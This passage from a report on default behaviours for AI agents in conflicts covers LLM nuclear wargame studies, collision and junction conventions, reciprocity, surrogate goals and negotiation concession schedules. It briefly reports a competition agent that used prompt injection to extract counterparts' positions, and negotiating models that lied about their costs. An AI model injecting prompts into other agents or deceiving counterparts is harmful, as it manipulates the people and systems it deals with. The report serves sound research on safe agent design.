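### How realistic the simulations are

The rules of Payne's game rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gained enough territory won outright. A model that made a concession would have lost territory. This rule is probably a large part of why the models never made concessions, which Payne finds puzzling and alarming.

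The accidents also went in only one direction. The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* is ironically titled after the result that two of the three all-out nuclear wars came from these accidents rather than from a model's choice. Payne acknowledges that 21 games is a small number, and he can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from the effect of the scenarios that contained them. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a national security website, praises the study's design but disputes the conclusion that AI will necessarily create dangerous new routes to escalation.

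Later results are more mixed. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, put two nuclear-armed AI players into a border crisis and were surprised when the players avoided war over several turns. The researchers had to raise the stakes to look for the escalation that earlier studies had led them to expect.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to choose among fixed options in 151 expert-written scenarios. In the scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but threatening to use them in 8% to 22%.

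That figure isn't directly comparable with 95%, because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers and Payne counted whole games. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions. If each decision had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of games would include at least one, so the difference in counting could account for about half the gap. The rest presumably comes from the scoring, the back-and-forth between players, or differences between the models.

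The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of the escalation questions, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Running an agent through a crisis once therefore reveals little about its default action.

Details unrelated to the counterpart's intent, such as language, can also change a model's answer. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a country whose opponent could not retaliate. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a strike in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs. Five of the nine models recommended a strike in nearly every condition, regardless of language. The scenario involved a single decision, and striking always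 won the game, so it tests restraint rather than escalation.

*I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), an informal test of newer models, found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck China in 10 of 12 runs when playing the United States, but never struck in the same scenario with the names swapped. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 didn't behave this way. Two copies of Sonnet on opposite sides of a crisis would therefore follow different defaults, and neither would expect this if it assumed the other reasoned the same way.

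Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, objects that even a model that could imitate human decision-making wouldn't capture how strange people are. This is a good reason not to use such games to predict what human leaders will do. It matters less to a designer choosing a default for an AI agent, who wants to know how the model itself behaves. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, similarly argues that wargames with language models shouldn't inform military planning without an auditable case that they are safe, but are useful for stress-testing the models themselves.

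### Rules for encounters between military machines

Countries can also try to agree in advance on how their machines should behave when they meet. In a 2021 CNAS report, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggest an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted dangerous manoeuvres between their ships and set up regular consultations.

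Such an agreement could cover how close autonomous vehicles may come to one another, which areas are off limits to them, and whom to call when something goes wrong. Because nobody can inspect the code inside another country's drone, the main attraction of such an agreement is that it deals with conduct that anyone nearby can see, such as whether the drone kept its distance. The countries could therefore enforce the rules without verifying intent.

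Machines could follow a "shoot-second" rule, firing only after something has fired at them. If every country adopted this rule, a machine would start a fight only by mistake. If each machine has a 1 in 10,000 chance per encounter of wrongly detecting an attack, two of them will start shooting at each other in about 1 encounter in 5,000, and each will then be responding to a real attack.

Existing rules may not cover machines. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* describes a Russian fighter that flew in front of an uncrewed aircraft and dumped fuel, which would have broken the Incidents at Sea Agreement if the aircraft had had a crew. Agreements also fail when a party gains by breaking them. CNAS cites submarines in the First World War, which couldn't follow the old rules for stopping merchant ships without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack. The United States and China signed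 agreements on air and sea encounters in 1998 and 2014, but incidents continued. *Uncrewed but Confident* reports that in scenario exercises such measures seemed likely to fail in a full-blown crisis, when countries would need them most.

The idea of an incidents agreement has attracted little work so far. The charity evaluator Founders Pledge gave CNAS $100,000 to study it. In Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, a participant in the resulting workshop guesses that people spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the time before. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence*, describes the global talks on military AI as deadlocked and sees smaller trust-building steps as a way forward. An incidents agreement would be one such step, but countries don't seem to have signed one yet.

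### Ceilings, delays and human confirmation

A designer who can't rely on an agreement can still limit the agent. The simplest limit is a ceiling on what the agent may do or lose, such as a maximum price, level of force or time in a standoff. A ceiling works even if the designer has completely misjudged the counterpart, and one side can adopt it alone.

In the war of attrition, a ceiling on waiting time doesn't lower the agent's average gain as long as the counterpart doesn't know about it. Every quitting time has the same expected gain of zero, so an agent that always leaves after 20 minutes does as well on average as one that might stay for three hours, and it never loses more than 20 minutes. Once the counterpart learns about the ceiling, it will wait 20 minutes and take the prize every time, so the agent would do better to leave at once. Since people eventually work out how a fleet of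 agents behaves, a designer should choose a ceiling that would still be acceptable if everyone knew it.

A cooling-off delay makes the agent wait before it responds again. This gives people time to notice that responses are overshooting, though it doesn't reduce how much each one overshoots. Where the two sides take turns, one of them can slow the whole exchange, as profnath did by updating its price only once a day. The agent needs something harmless to do while it waits, such as keeping its last price. A delay works poorly if the counterpart can use the time to take what is contested, or if waiting uses up the time before a deadline. Payne's results suggest checking an agent especially carefully when it is about to run out of time.

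Human confirmation is the safeguard against escalation that governments promise most often. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But a person can stop an exchange only if it is slow enough to follow, so fast agents also need a built-in delay. Requests can also pile up, as they did for Waymo's remote workers during the San Francisco power cut, and CNAS warns that people tend to trust a machine's judgement too readily. It makes sense for an agent to ask for approval only before steps that are large or hard to reverse, and to stay at its current level of escalation if nobody answers.

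A machine that has lost contact with its controllers can't ask anyone how far it may escalate, so those limits have to be stored on board. Its permission to use force should expire after a set time unless someone renews it.

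## Writing a conditional rule instead of a fixed default

Counterparts can exploit an agent that always yields, and two agents that always hold firm will collide. A conditional rule can avoid both problems by making the agent's choice depend on something it can observe, such as which side another car is coming from, whether that car has started to brake, or what the counterpart did last time. Agents can also agree in advance on a less harmful form of conflict for when neither yields.

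### Conventions based on role

In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced what biologists now call the hawk-dove game, to explain why animals of the same species seldom fight to the death. Two animals want the same prize. A hawk fights until one side is hurt, while a dove backs down if the other fights. Suppose the prize is worth 2 points and an injury takes away 10 points.

- When two hawks meet, each wins half the time, so each averages (2 − 10) / 2 = −4.
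- When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 2 and the dove gets 0.
- When two doves meet, they share the prize and get 1 each.

These are chicken payoffs, with a break-even belief of 0.8. Hawks do better than doves when more than 80% of the population are doves and worse when fewer are, so the population settles at 20% hawks. Everyone then gets an average payoff of 0.8. Without fights the average would be 1. The 0.2 difference comes from the 4% of encounters in which two hawks meet.

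Maynard Smith also described a "bourgeois" rule, under which an animal holds firm if it is the owner and yields if it is the intruder. If every animal follows this rule and is the owner half the time, nobody fights. Owners get 2 and intruders get 0, so each animal averages (2 + 0) / 2 = 1.

The rule is also hard to exploit, because an animal in a population that follows it does worse by always holding firm or always yielding. An animal that always holds firm gets 2 as owner but −4 as intruder, an average of −1. One that always yields gets 1 as owner, because the intruder backs down too, and 0 as intruder, an average of 0.5.

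A rule that owners win can work even if the owner isn't stronger and doesn't want the prize more. A rule that intruders win would produce the same payoffs, as long as everyone followed it. Priority for the car on the right works the same way, since being on that side doesn't make a driver more deserving.

Conventions fail when the two sides disagree about their roles. If both think they are the owner, each gets −4 instead of an average of 1. If this happens in more than 4% of encounters, the convention does worse than the mixed population. At a junction, "whoever arrives first" is risky because two drivers who arrive half a second apart may both think they were first. "Whoever comes from the right" is easier to agree on, but if four cars arrive from four directions, each has another on its right, so all four should wait.

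Some counterparts also don't know the convention, such as a child on a bicycle or a visitor from a country with a different rule. An owner that follows the bourgeois rule strictly will fight them, so a convention needs a provision for counterparts that don't follow it.

### Rule 17 at sea

The international collision regulations for ships have such a provision. When two power-driven vessels are crossing, the one with the other on its starboard (right) side has to keep out of the way. This is the give-way vessel, and the other is the stand-on vessel. Rule 17, which CustomsMobile's *Action by stand-on vessel (Rule 17)* reproduces from the US code, sets out what the stand-on vessel does:

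1. It must keep its course and speed.
2. It may manoeuvre to avoid a collision as soon as it becomes apparent that the give-way vessel isn't taking appropriate action.
3. It must act once the vessels are so close that the give-way vessel can no longer avoid a collision alone.

Practical Boat Owner's *Stand-on vessel* explains that holding course makes the stand-on vessel easy to avoid, whereas two vessels that both change course could collide. For the same reason, a stand-on vessel that acts early in a crossing should, if possible, avoid turning to port (left) for a vessel on its port side. The give-way vessel will probably turn to starboard, and the two would then be turning towards each other.

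The U.S. Coast Guard (1973) told mariners that the revised rules would let the stand-on vessel take the second step somewhat earlier than before. Acting earlier leaves more room for error but raises the chance that both vessels manoeuvre at once.

A programmer would have to turn "becomes apparent" into a number. The third step is also hard to calculate, because it depends on how quickly the other ship can turn. Suppose two ships are closing at 10 metres per second and the give-way ship needs 90 seconds to get clear. The stand-on ship must then act at 900 metres. If the programmer assumed 60 seconds, the stand-on ship will wait until 600 metres and act 30 seconds late.

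The captain of a give-way vessel could exploit Rule 17 by never giving way, since the stand-on vessel must eventually move. The rule discourages this by assigning blame rather than by letting the ships collide. Under its last paragraph (FindLaw, *Action by stand-on vessel (Rule 17)*), the give-way vessel keeps its duty to give way throughout, so a captain who forces the other ship to turn has still broken the rules.

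### Reciprocity in repeated encounters

If two agents meet many times, each can base its choice on what the other did before. The best-known rule of this kind is tit-for-tat, which yields in the first round and then copies the counterpart's last move. Anatol Rapoport submitted it to computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, and it won, according to the review *Evolutionary games on graphs*. A counterpart that holds firm against tit-for-tat gains once, but must give the gain back before tit-for-tat yields again.

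The tournaments used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which T is 5, R is 3, P is 1 and S is 0. Two tit-for-tat players get 3 each in every round until one makes a mistake. Here player A holds firm by accident in round 2:

| Round | A | B | Payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yields | Yields | 3, 3 |
| 2 | Holds firm (mistake) | Yields | 5, 0 |
| 3 | Yields | Holds firm | 0, 5 |
| 4 | Holds firm | Yields | 5, 0 |

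They keep taking turns to retaliate, averaging 2.5 each, until one of them makes another mistake. If that mistake is yielding, they return to yielding together. If it is holding firm, both hold firm and get 1 each until a third mistake starts the alternation again. In the long run they spend a quarter of the rounds yielding together, half alternating and a quarter both holding firm, for an average of 0.25 × 3 + 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.25. Making mistakes rarer doesn't change this average, because the pair needs a mistake to leave any of the three patterns and so stays in each one longer.

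One remedy is to retaliate only after the counterpart has held firm twice in a row. But a counterpart that works this out can hold firm every other round without punishment and average a payoff of 4 per round, while its victim averages 1.5. Generous tit-for-tat avoids this exploitation by forgiving at random, as *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) explains.

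Let g be the probability that the agent forgives a counterpart for holding firm. A counterpart that holds firm once gains 2 in that round (5 instead of 3). If it yields in the next round, it loses 3 with probability 1 − g, because it gets 0 instead of 3 when the agent retaliates. It gains overall if 2 is more than 3(1 − g), which means g is above one third. The agent can therefore forgive up to one offence in three without giving the counterpart a reason to hold firm.

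At that rate, a mistake leads to two retaliations on average before one side forgives and both return to yielding. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) proves that two generous strategies of this kind always return to yielding, whereas plain tit-for-tat may not. When mistakes are rare, the average stays close to 3.

Forgiveness slightly lowers an agent's payoff against a counterpart that always holds firm. The generous agent averages 0.67 a round, while one that always held firm would get 1. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) found that a forgiving strategy did well when players made mistakes, but not when cooperation was worth too little or exploiters already dominated the population. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (Dal Bó and Pujals, 2012) also favored forgiveness, showing mathematically that unforgiving strategies earn less than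 forgiving ones when players are patient and mistakes are rare.

Reciprocity works only if the agent can recognise its counterpart, remember what it did and expect to meet it again. Identity credentials help with recognition, since a counterpart that can change its name can escape a bad record. How forgiving the agent can be depends on how likely another meeting is. If the chance of another round is 90%, the safe limit on g falls from one in three to about one in four. If the chance is below two in three, even plain tit-for-tat does not deter a counterpart from holding firm.

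Two companies whose agents trade every week are more likely to meet these conditions than two strangers at a junction. Retaliation is also a bad idea in the game of chicken, where an agent that punishes a counterpart for holding firm risks a crash. A robotaxi fleet could in principle remember which drivers had pushed in, but it would have to track people's number plates.

### Probing before committing

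An agent that will never meet its counterpart again can still learn something during the encounter. Suppose the car at the junction can slow down, which adds 1 second, and watch the other driver before choosing. Our car crosses with a 1-second delay if the other driver yields, and otherwise waits, for a total delay of 6 seconds. If nine in ten drivers yield, the average delay is 1.5 seconds, compared with 3.2 seconds for braking straight away.

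Some drivers will take the slowing as a sign of weakness and go first. With the earlier junction payoffs, probing still beats braking outright if more than a third of drivers yield after seeing the car slow down.

The agent should respond to moves that are hard or impossible to reverse. Sounding a horn commits a driver to nothing, but braking hard takes time to undo. Some moves are physically irreversible. A car moving at 10 m/s with a maximum braking rate of 6 m/s² needs 8.3 metres to stop. Once it is closer than that to a junction, it will enter the junction whatever its driver wants. A non-refundable deposit plays a similar role in a negotiation.

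Slowing down also lets a driver decide later. The fast car in this example has to decide at least 0.83 seconds before it reaches the junction. A car moving at 3 metres per second can stop in about 1.3 metres, so it can wait until about 0.4 seconds before. The slower driver therefore sees whether the faster one has committed before choosing. Sequential Chicken also breaks the encounter into steps, but both sides move at once and may have to gamble at the end.

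### Contingency games

*Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2023) turned probing into a method for planning a robot's movements. In its main example, a car approaches a pedestrian who is in the middle of the road and might walk on to the right or turn back to the left. The car assigns a probability to each intention and calculates a plan for each. The two plans must be identical until the branching time, when the car expects to know which intention the pedestrian has, and can differ after that.

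The car chooses the pair of plans with the lowest average cost, weighted by the probabilities. The problem is a game because the pedestrian also reacts to the car, so for each intention the method looks for an equilibrium between their movements.

The branching time strongly affects how the car behaves. If it is immediate, the car plans as if the intention were already known and follows the plan for the likelier one. When the two intentions are equally likely, this puts it on a collision course half the time. If the branching time is at the end of the planning period, the car plans as if the intention will never become known. Both sides of the road then look blocked and it brakes hard, much like the freezing robot. With a branching time in between, it eases forward along a path that is safe for both intentions.

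Peters and colleagues tested the method in simulations of this scene and of a car overtaking on a motorway. They used 70 starting positions and five levels of human unpredictability, and the car replanned every 0.2 seconds. Planners that relied on a single prediction failed significantly more often than the others, which all failed less than 1% of the time. The contingency planner also made better progress than one that assumed its uncertainty would last. It did even better when the researchers gave it the true branching time, which a real car has to estimate.

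Each simulated person had a fixed intention from a short list that the car already knew, and the planner assumed that the person's movements would soon reveal it. This is reasonable for a pedestrian walking to one side of the road, but a driver who is bluffing will try to hide their intention until after the branching time.

### Changing what a conflict costs

Conventions, reciprocity and probing reduce how often both sides hold firm. Agents could also reduce the harm when both sides do hold firm. In Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Alice fears that someone will threaten to kill her for money. She therefore makes herself care just as strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere 42.82 cm across. A blackmailer can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice might still pay, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, the result is a harmless metal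 ball. Preventing the sphere is a surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats away from what somebody really cares about.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives a business example. A rival threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless Bob's AI agent pulls out of a market. Bob tells his agent to treat a threat to burn $100 the same way it treats the advertising threat. Suppose the agent refuses 30% of the time and the advertising would cost Bob $1,000. Each advertising threat then does him $300 of damage on average, while a threat to burn money does none. The rival spends the same amount and has the same chance of success, so it has no reason to object.

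Oesterheld and colleagues tried to build a surrogate goal into older language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, using 101 scenarios. Prompting a model to adopt the goal worked poorly. A three-step method worked much better, in which the model checks for a surrogate threat, rewrites it as an ordinary one, and answers the rewritten version in a fresh session. The fresh session matters because a model that knows the threat is harmless may be less willing to give in. Fine-tuning worked about as well but had more side effects in situations where money might burn for reasons other than a threat. The experiment shows that a model can respond the same way to both kinds of threat, but not that real blackmailers would switch to the surrogate threat.

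Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, which *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) defines as a change to a game that is certain to leave every player at least as well off. The players don't need to estimate how the original game would have gone, but they do have to assume that their representatives never choose an option that is worse in every case, and that the representatives play two games with the same structure in the same way.

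*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows how this could work in the game of chicken. In its example, each player gets −9 if both hold firm and 3 if both yield. If only one yields, it gets 1 and the other gets 5.

1. The players agree to write their choices on paper instead of acting them out.
2. If both write "hold firm", they really yield, which gives them 3 each. They then pay 24 to an outsider, so each ends up with −9, as if they had crashed.
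3. After any other pair of choices, they get the usual payoffs.
4. Before they play, the outsider pays them for the chance of receiving the 24.

The paper game has the same payoffs as the real one, so the players have no new reason to hold firm or yield. In the equilibrium that treats them alike, each holds firm one time in six. The outsider has a 1 in 36 chance of getting 24, which is worth 0.67. If the outsider pays 0.67, each player gains 0.33 whatever happens, and nobody crashes.

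One objection to these ideas concerns credibility. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out that people judge what others care about by watching them, but a good surrogate goal shouldn't affect behaviour until somebody makes a threat. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, avoid part of this problem by using only promises that others can check afterwards, such as a promise to act on the result of a paper game. Baumann also notes that the threatener may have private information. For example, if Bob's rival has unused advertising credit, the old threat would cost it less than burning cash.

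A more serious objection is that making conflict harmless gives people a reason to seek it. Once refusing a threat leads only to burnt money, Bob would like his agent to refuse every time, and a rival that expects this will go back to negative advertising. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, says that counterparts will join such a scheme only if it doesn't lead the other side to demand more. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) identifies conditions under which each agent would choose to take part. According to the Center, these include being able to check precisely how the other agent would have acted in different circumstances, which is difficult for a language model.

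The parties may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments made improvements available in many more randomly generated games, but tended to make it harder to agree on one.

For now, these schemes look most useful for companies that can sign contracts before their agents meet. Two cars meeting at a junction have no time to arrange a paper game. A surrogate goal wouldn't help them either, because the other driver wants the gap and isn't threatening a crash to get something else.

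### A complete rule for the unmarked junction

The following rule combines a convention with probing. It assumes a country where the car on the right has priority, and it only covers encounters with one other car. The car should always stop for pedestrians.

```
slow to 3 m/s before the junction

role = FIRST    if the other car is coming from the left
       SECOND   if it is coming from the right
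       UNCLEAR  if the two sides could disagree about this

10 times a second, until across:

    t     = seconds needed to cross and clear the other
            car's path, plus 0.5
    reach = distance the other car could cover in t
            at full acceleration

    if the view is blocked or anyone is in the way:
        stop
    else if the other car has passed, or is farther
            away than reach:
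        cross
    else if the other car is moving:
        brake to a stop, starting 2 m from its path
        if role is FIRST and 4 m from it otherwise
    else if the other car has stood still for the
            waiting time:
        move forward at 1 m/s
        if the other car moves: stop, set role to UNCLEAR
        on reaching its path: cross

waiting time = 1 s if FIRST
               5 s if SECOND
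               a new random time from 2 to 5 s if UNCLEAR

after 30 s: ask a remote worker, and keep following
            the rule until somebody answers
```

Suppose our car has priority. It is 12 metres from the other car's path and moving at 3 metres per second. The other car is 40 metres from our path and moving at 10 metres per second, so both would arrive in 4 seconds. Each car is 5 metres long and each path is 3 metres wide. Our car can accelerate at 2 m/s², and the rule assumes that the other can accelerate at 3 m/s².

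**A yielder** brakes at once, at 3 m/s². After 2 seconds it is 26 metres away and has slowed to 4 m/s. Our car needs 2.5 seconds to get clear, or 3 with the margin. Even if the other driver changed their mind and accelerated fully, they could cover only 25.9 metres in that time, so our car crosses without having to trust them. It is clear 4.5 seconds after the start.

**A committed driver** keeps going at 10 metres per second. Our car starts braking 2 metres from the other's path, after 3.3 seconds, and stops 0.7 metres short of it. The other car passes, and our car is clear after just under 8 seconds.

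**A bluffer** also keeps going and sounds the horn, but plans to brake if our car doesn't give way. To stop 2 metres short of our car's path, it has to start braking at 6 m/s² after about 3 seconds. Our car is still rolling forward at that point, so the bluffer brakes. Our car then stops too, because the bluffer is still moving. Once the bluffer has stood still for a second, our car moves off and is clear after just under 9 seconds, so the bluffer has braked hard without gaining anything.

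The random waiting time is for cases where both cars think they have priority. If both follow this rule, they stop, start together and stop again. Each then waits for a random time before starting again. They will start within half a second of each other about 31% of the time, so the chance of three such failures in a row is about 3%.

The rule depends on the assumed acceleration, just as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety depends on assumed braking. Some electric cars can accelerate at 6 m/s², and using that figure would make our car wait about a second longer before crossing in front of the yielding car. A stationary driver could also accelerate into our car once it is in their path. Starting 2 metres away and accelerating at 3 m/s², they would hit our car at about 12 km/h, which is bad but much less dangerous than a crash at full speed.

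Drivers can still exploit the rule by actually arriving too fast to stop. They will get through first, even without priority, so the operator would still need camera footage and fines to discourage them.

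## Setting the default for a negotiating agent

A negotiating agent usually has minutes or days to judge its counterpart, while a car at a junction has a few seconds to judge the other driver. The agent can therefore make small concessions one at a time and see what the counterpart does in return. It can also ask for terms that protect its owner if the counterpart turns out to be dishonest.

### What to fix before the conversation starts

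The owner should settle four things in advance: a reservation value, an opening offer, a schedule of concessions and a time to walk away.

The reservation value is the worst deal the owner would accept. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the price at which a negotiator is indifferent between accepting and taking its best alternative. An agent selling a used machine might have an even chance of getting $450 from another buyer next week, and otherwise get $380 from a scrap dealer. That alternative averages $415, minus $15 to store the machine for the week, so the reservation value is $400.

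A separate program should hold this number and block any worse deal, even if the counterpart has persuaded the language model to accept it. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had models negotiate over cars, electronics and houses. Some buyers' agents overspent their budgets, and some sellers' agents accepted less than the wholesale cost. Those models are old now, and most of the newer ones in *PieArena* kept to their limits at least 99% of the time, though the worst did so only 95% of the time. A check in code is very easy to add and would catch the remaining violations.

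A separate program also helps keep the limit secret. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection to make its counterparts reveal their positions. A model can't reveal a limit it has never seen, so the program could tell the model only what price to ask in the current round. The counterpart may still work out the limit from the pattern of offers. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) acknowledges that its scores leave out this leak.

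The opening offer seems to matter a great deal when language models negotiate with each other. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had models negotiate car sales with ten terms, and the final deals followed the first proposed price much more closely than what either side actually valued. This favours making the first offer, at the most ambitious price the agent can justify, so our seller opens at $600.

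The walk-away time should come before the alternative expires. If the other buyer wants an answer by noon on Friday, the agent should stop negotiating by 11. It should not reveal this time, or any other limit on how long it will wait, to the counterpart.

### Concession schedules

A time-dependent schedule lowers the price as the deadline approaches, whatever the counterpart does. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) traces such formulas to a 1998 paper by Faratin, Sierra and Jennings. A common version, for a seller, is:

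price in round t = opening − (opening − final) × (t / T)^(1/β)

T is the last round, and β sets how fast the agent concedes. According to *Reaching Unanimous Agreements Within Agent-Based Negotiation Teams* (2016), the agent concedes the same amount every round when β is 1. When β is below 1, it concedes little until the end, which researchers call a Boulware strategy. When β is above 1, it makes most of its concessions in the first few rounds and is called a conceder.

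This table shows the asking price over ten rounds, starting at $600 and ending at the $400 reservation value.

| Round | Fast (β = 5) | Linear (β = 1) | Slow (β = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $600 | $600 | $600 |
| 2 | $455 | $560 | $600 |
| 4 | $433 | $520 | $598 |
| 6 | $419 | $480 | $584 |
| 8 | $409 | $440 | $534 |
| 9 | $404 | $420 | $482 |
| 10 | $400 | $400 | $400 |

A behaviour-dependent schedule bases concessions on the counterpart's moves instead of on time. The simplest is a form of tit-for-tat, in which the agent first drops its price by $20, then matches whatever the buyer conceded in the previous round.

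The next table compares the four schedules against two buyers, each willing to pay up to $550. One starts at $380 and adds $20 a round, while the other stays at $420. The agent accepts as soon as the buyer's bid matches or exceeds the price the agent would ask next.

| Agent's schedule | Buyer that adds $20 a round | Buyer that stays at $420 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | $440 in round 3 | $420 in round 5 |
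| Linear | $480 in round 5 | $420 in round 8 |
| Slow | $540 in round 8 | $420 in round 9 |
| Matching | $480 in round 5 | No sale |

The slow schedule earns $100 more than the fast one from the buyer that raises its offer. Against the buyer that never raises its offer, all three time-dependent schedules end at the same price, and their speed affects only how long the buyer waits. That buyer gets $130 of the $150 available to the two sides. The matching agent concedes nothing to this buyer, but it loses a sale that would have left its owner $20 better off.

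*AAPPeC* (2015) cites a proof that when the goods don't lose value over time, an agent with a time-dependent strategy does best to keep its opening price until its deadline, whatever its partner does. When both sides do this, the outcome depends on the last few moments, and the sale fails if one side's deadline passes before the other has moved from its opening price.

### Dealing with a counterpart that never moves

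*Unanimously acceptable agreements for negotiation teams in unpredictable domains* (2016) describes a competition agent called Nice Tit-for-Tat, which matches its counterpart's concessions for most of the negotiation. Near the deadline, it accepts an offer that it doesn't expect to improve in the time left. This avoids losing the sale, but a buyer that knows the rule can refuse to concede and wait for the deadline.

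The agent in *ChargingBoul* (2025) takes a harder line. It makes late concessions to opponents that concede slowly, but none to those that never concede, because over a whole tournament a failed deal hurts those opponents more than it hurts ChargingBoul. That makes sense in a tournament, where a rival's low score is useful, but someone with one machine to sell gains nothing when the buyer does badly.

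Another option is to end the schedule above the reservation value. If the seller thinks the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between $400 and $600, and expects every buyer to wait for the final price, it can calculate the best one:

| Final price | Chance the buyer can pay it | Gain over $400 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 100% | $0 | $0 |
| $450 | 75% | $50 | $37.50 |
| $500 | 50% | $100 | $50 |
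| $550 | 25% | $150 | $37.50 |

A final price of $500 is best for the seller, but it loses half the sales, all of which would have benefited both sides. It also works only if the agent walks away from lower bids. If the bid in the last round is $420, walking away costs the seller $20, so the final price has to be in code that the agent can't override.

For a one-off sale with a poor alternative, it seems reasonable for the agent to lower its price slowly and end near the reservation value. An owner whose agent makes the same kind of sale every week should set a higher final price, because buyers will eventually learn to wait.

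### Do language models concede too much?

A language model that has only a goal and a limit has to improvise its concessions, and early models gave a lot away. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, then replayed the same games with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models made cautious offers that others usually accepted. Some offers gave up as many as five chips for one, and many left the model worse off. GPT-4o still gained about as much overall as people did, while Gemini 1.5 Pro gained less. A hand-coded statistical agent gained the most, even though the other players often rejected its offers. Both language models are now obsolete, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

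*Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, a study from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. It compared the models' play with the equilibrium in auctions, markets and public goods games simple enough for that equilibrium to be calculated. The models conceded more than they should have and were vulnerable to pressure and to anchoring (being drawn towards the first number mentioned).

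Stronger models do better, at least on price. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5 against business students at the end of a negotiation course. In a property sale where only the price was at stake, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the gains. In a job negotiation with seven issues, the students took 53.8%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The property result may overstate GPT-5's skill, because it always played the buyer, and that role may have had a built-in advantage.

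Later results also suggest that over-concession depends on the model. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models run a simulated online business for a year and bargain with suppliers. On its scale of how much of the bargaining range a model kept, accepting the first quote would have scored 0.50, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.811 and Kimi K2.6, the weakest, scored 0.596. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that more capable models captured more value in supply contracts and were better at avoiding contracts that were worse for them than no deal.

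Reaching agreement is no longer a useful measure of negotiating skill. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 13 agents against simulated counterparts and found that the leading models nearly always closed a deal when one was possible, but differed in how much they got from it. An agent that always reaches a deal may just be conceding whenever it has to.

### Knowing the counterpart's limit doesn't help much

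Models are bad at using information about a counterpart. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), copies of the same model haggled over cheap groceries for up to six rounds. With Claude Opus 4.7, the buyer got 69% of the gains and the seller 28%, even though the seller had information on both sides' limits and the buyer only on its own. Theory predicts that the seller should do better. All five models tested, including GPT-5.5, showed the same reversal, and it also appeared when the buyer had more information.

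The opening offers explain most of this. An agent that didn't know the other's limit made an opening offer beyond that limit in about two thirds of trials, so it started from a stronger position. The informed agent opened more softly and conceded more. In Cosentino and colleagues' car sales, the models similarly worked out what the other side wanted but tended to give it away without getting enough in return. Requiring the models to name something to ask for with every concession didn't make the final deals more efficient.

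If an owner knows the counterpart's limit, a program should therefore use it to calculate the opening price and the schedule. Giving the model the limit as background information could make the result worse.

The informed agents also misled their counterparts, with no visible benefit. One Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller, whose real limit was $1.29, described $1.95 as a fair price with a small markup over cost. Lying seems to help only slightly in other settings. In *PieArena*, Gemini 3 Pro had a lie rate of about 40% and Grok 4 about 11%, and models that lied more than their counterparts captured slightly more value. An owner probably loses little by forbidding false statements. However, Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that training a small model purely for profit made it a stronger but less honest bargainer.

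### Warm and dominant agents

The competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues shows most clearly how an agent's manner affects its results. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and negotiated with all the others, for about 120,000 negotiations in total. A language model rated how much each agent's instructions emphasised warmth and dominance.

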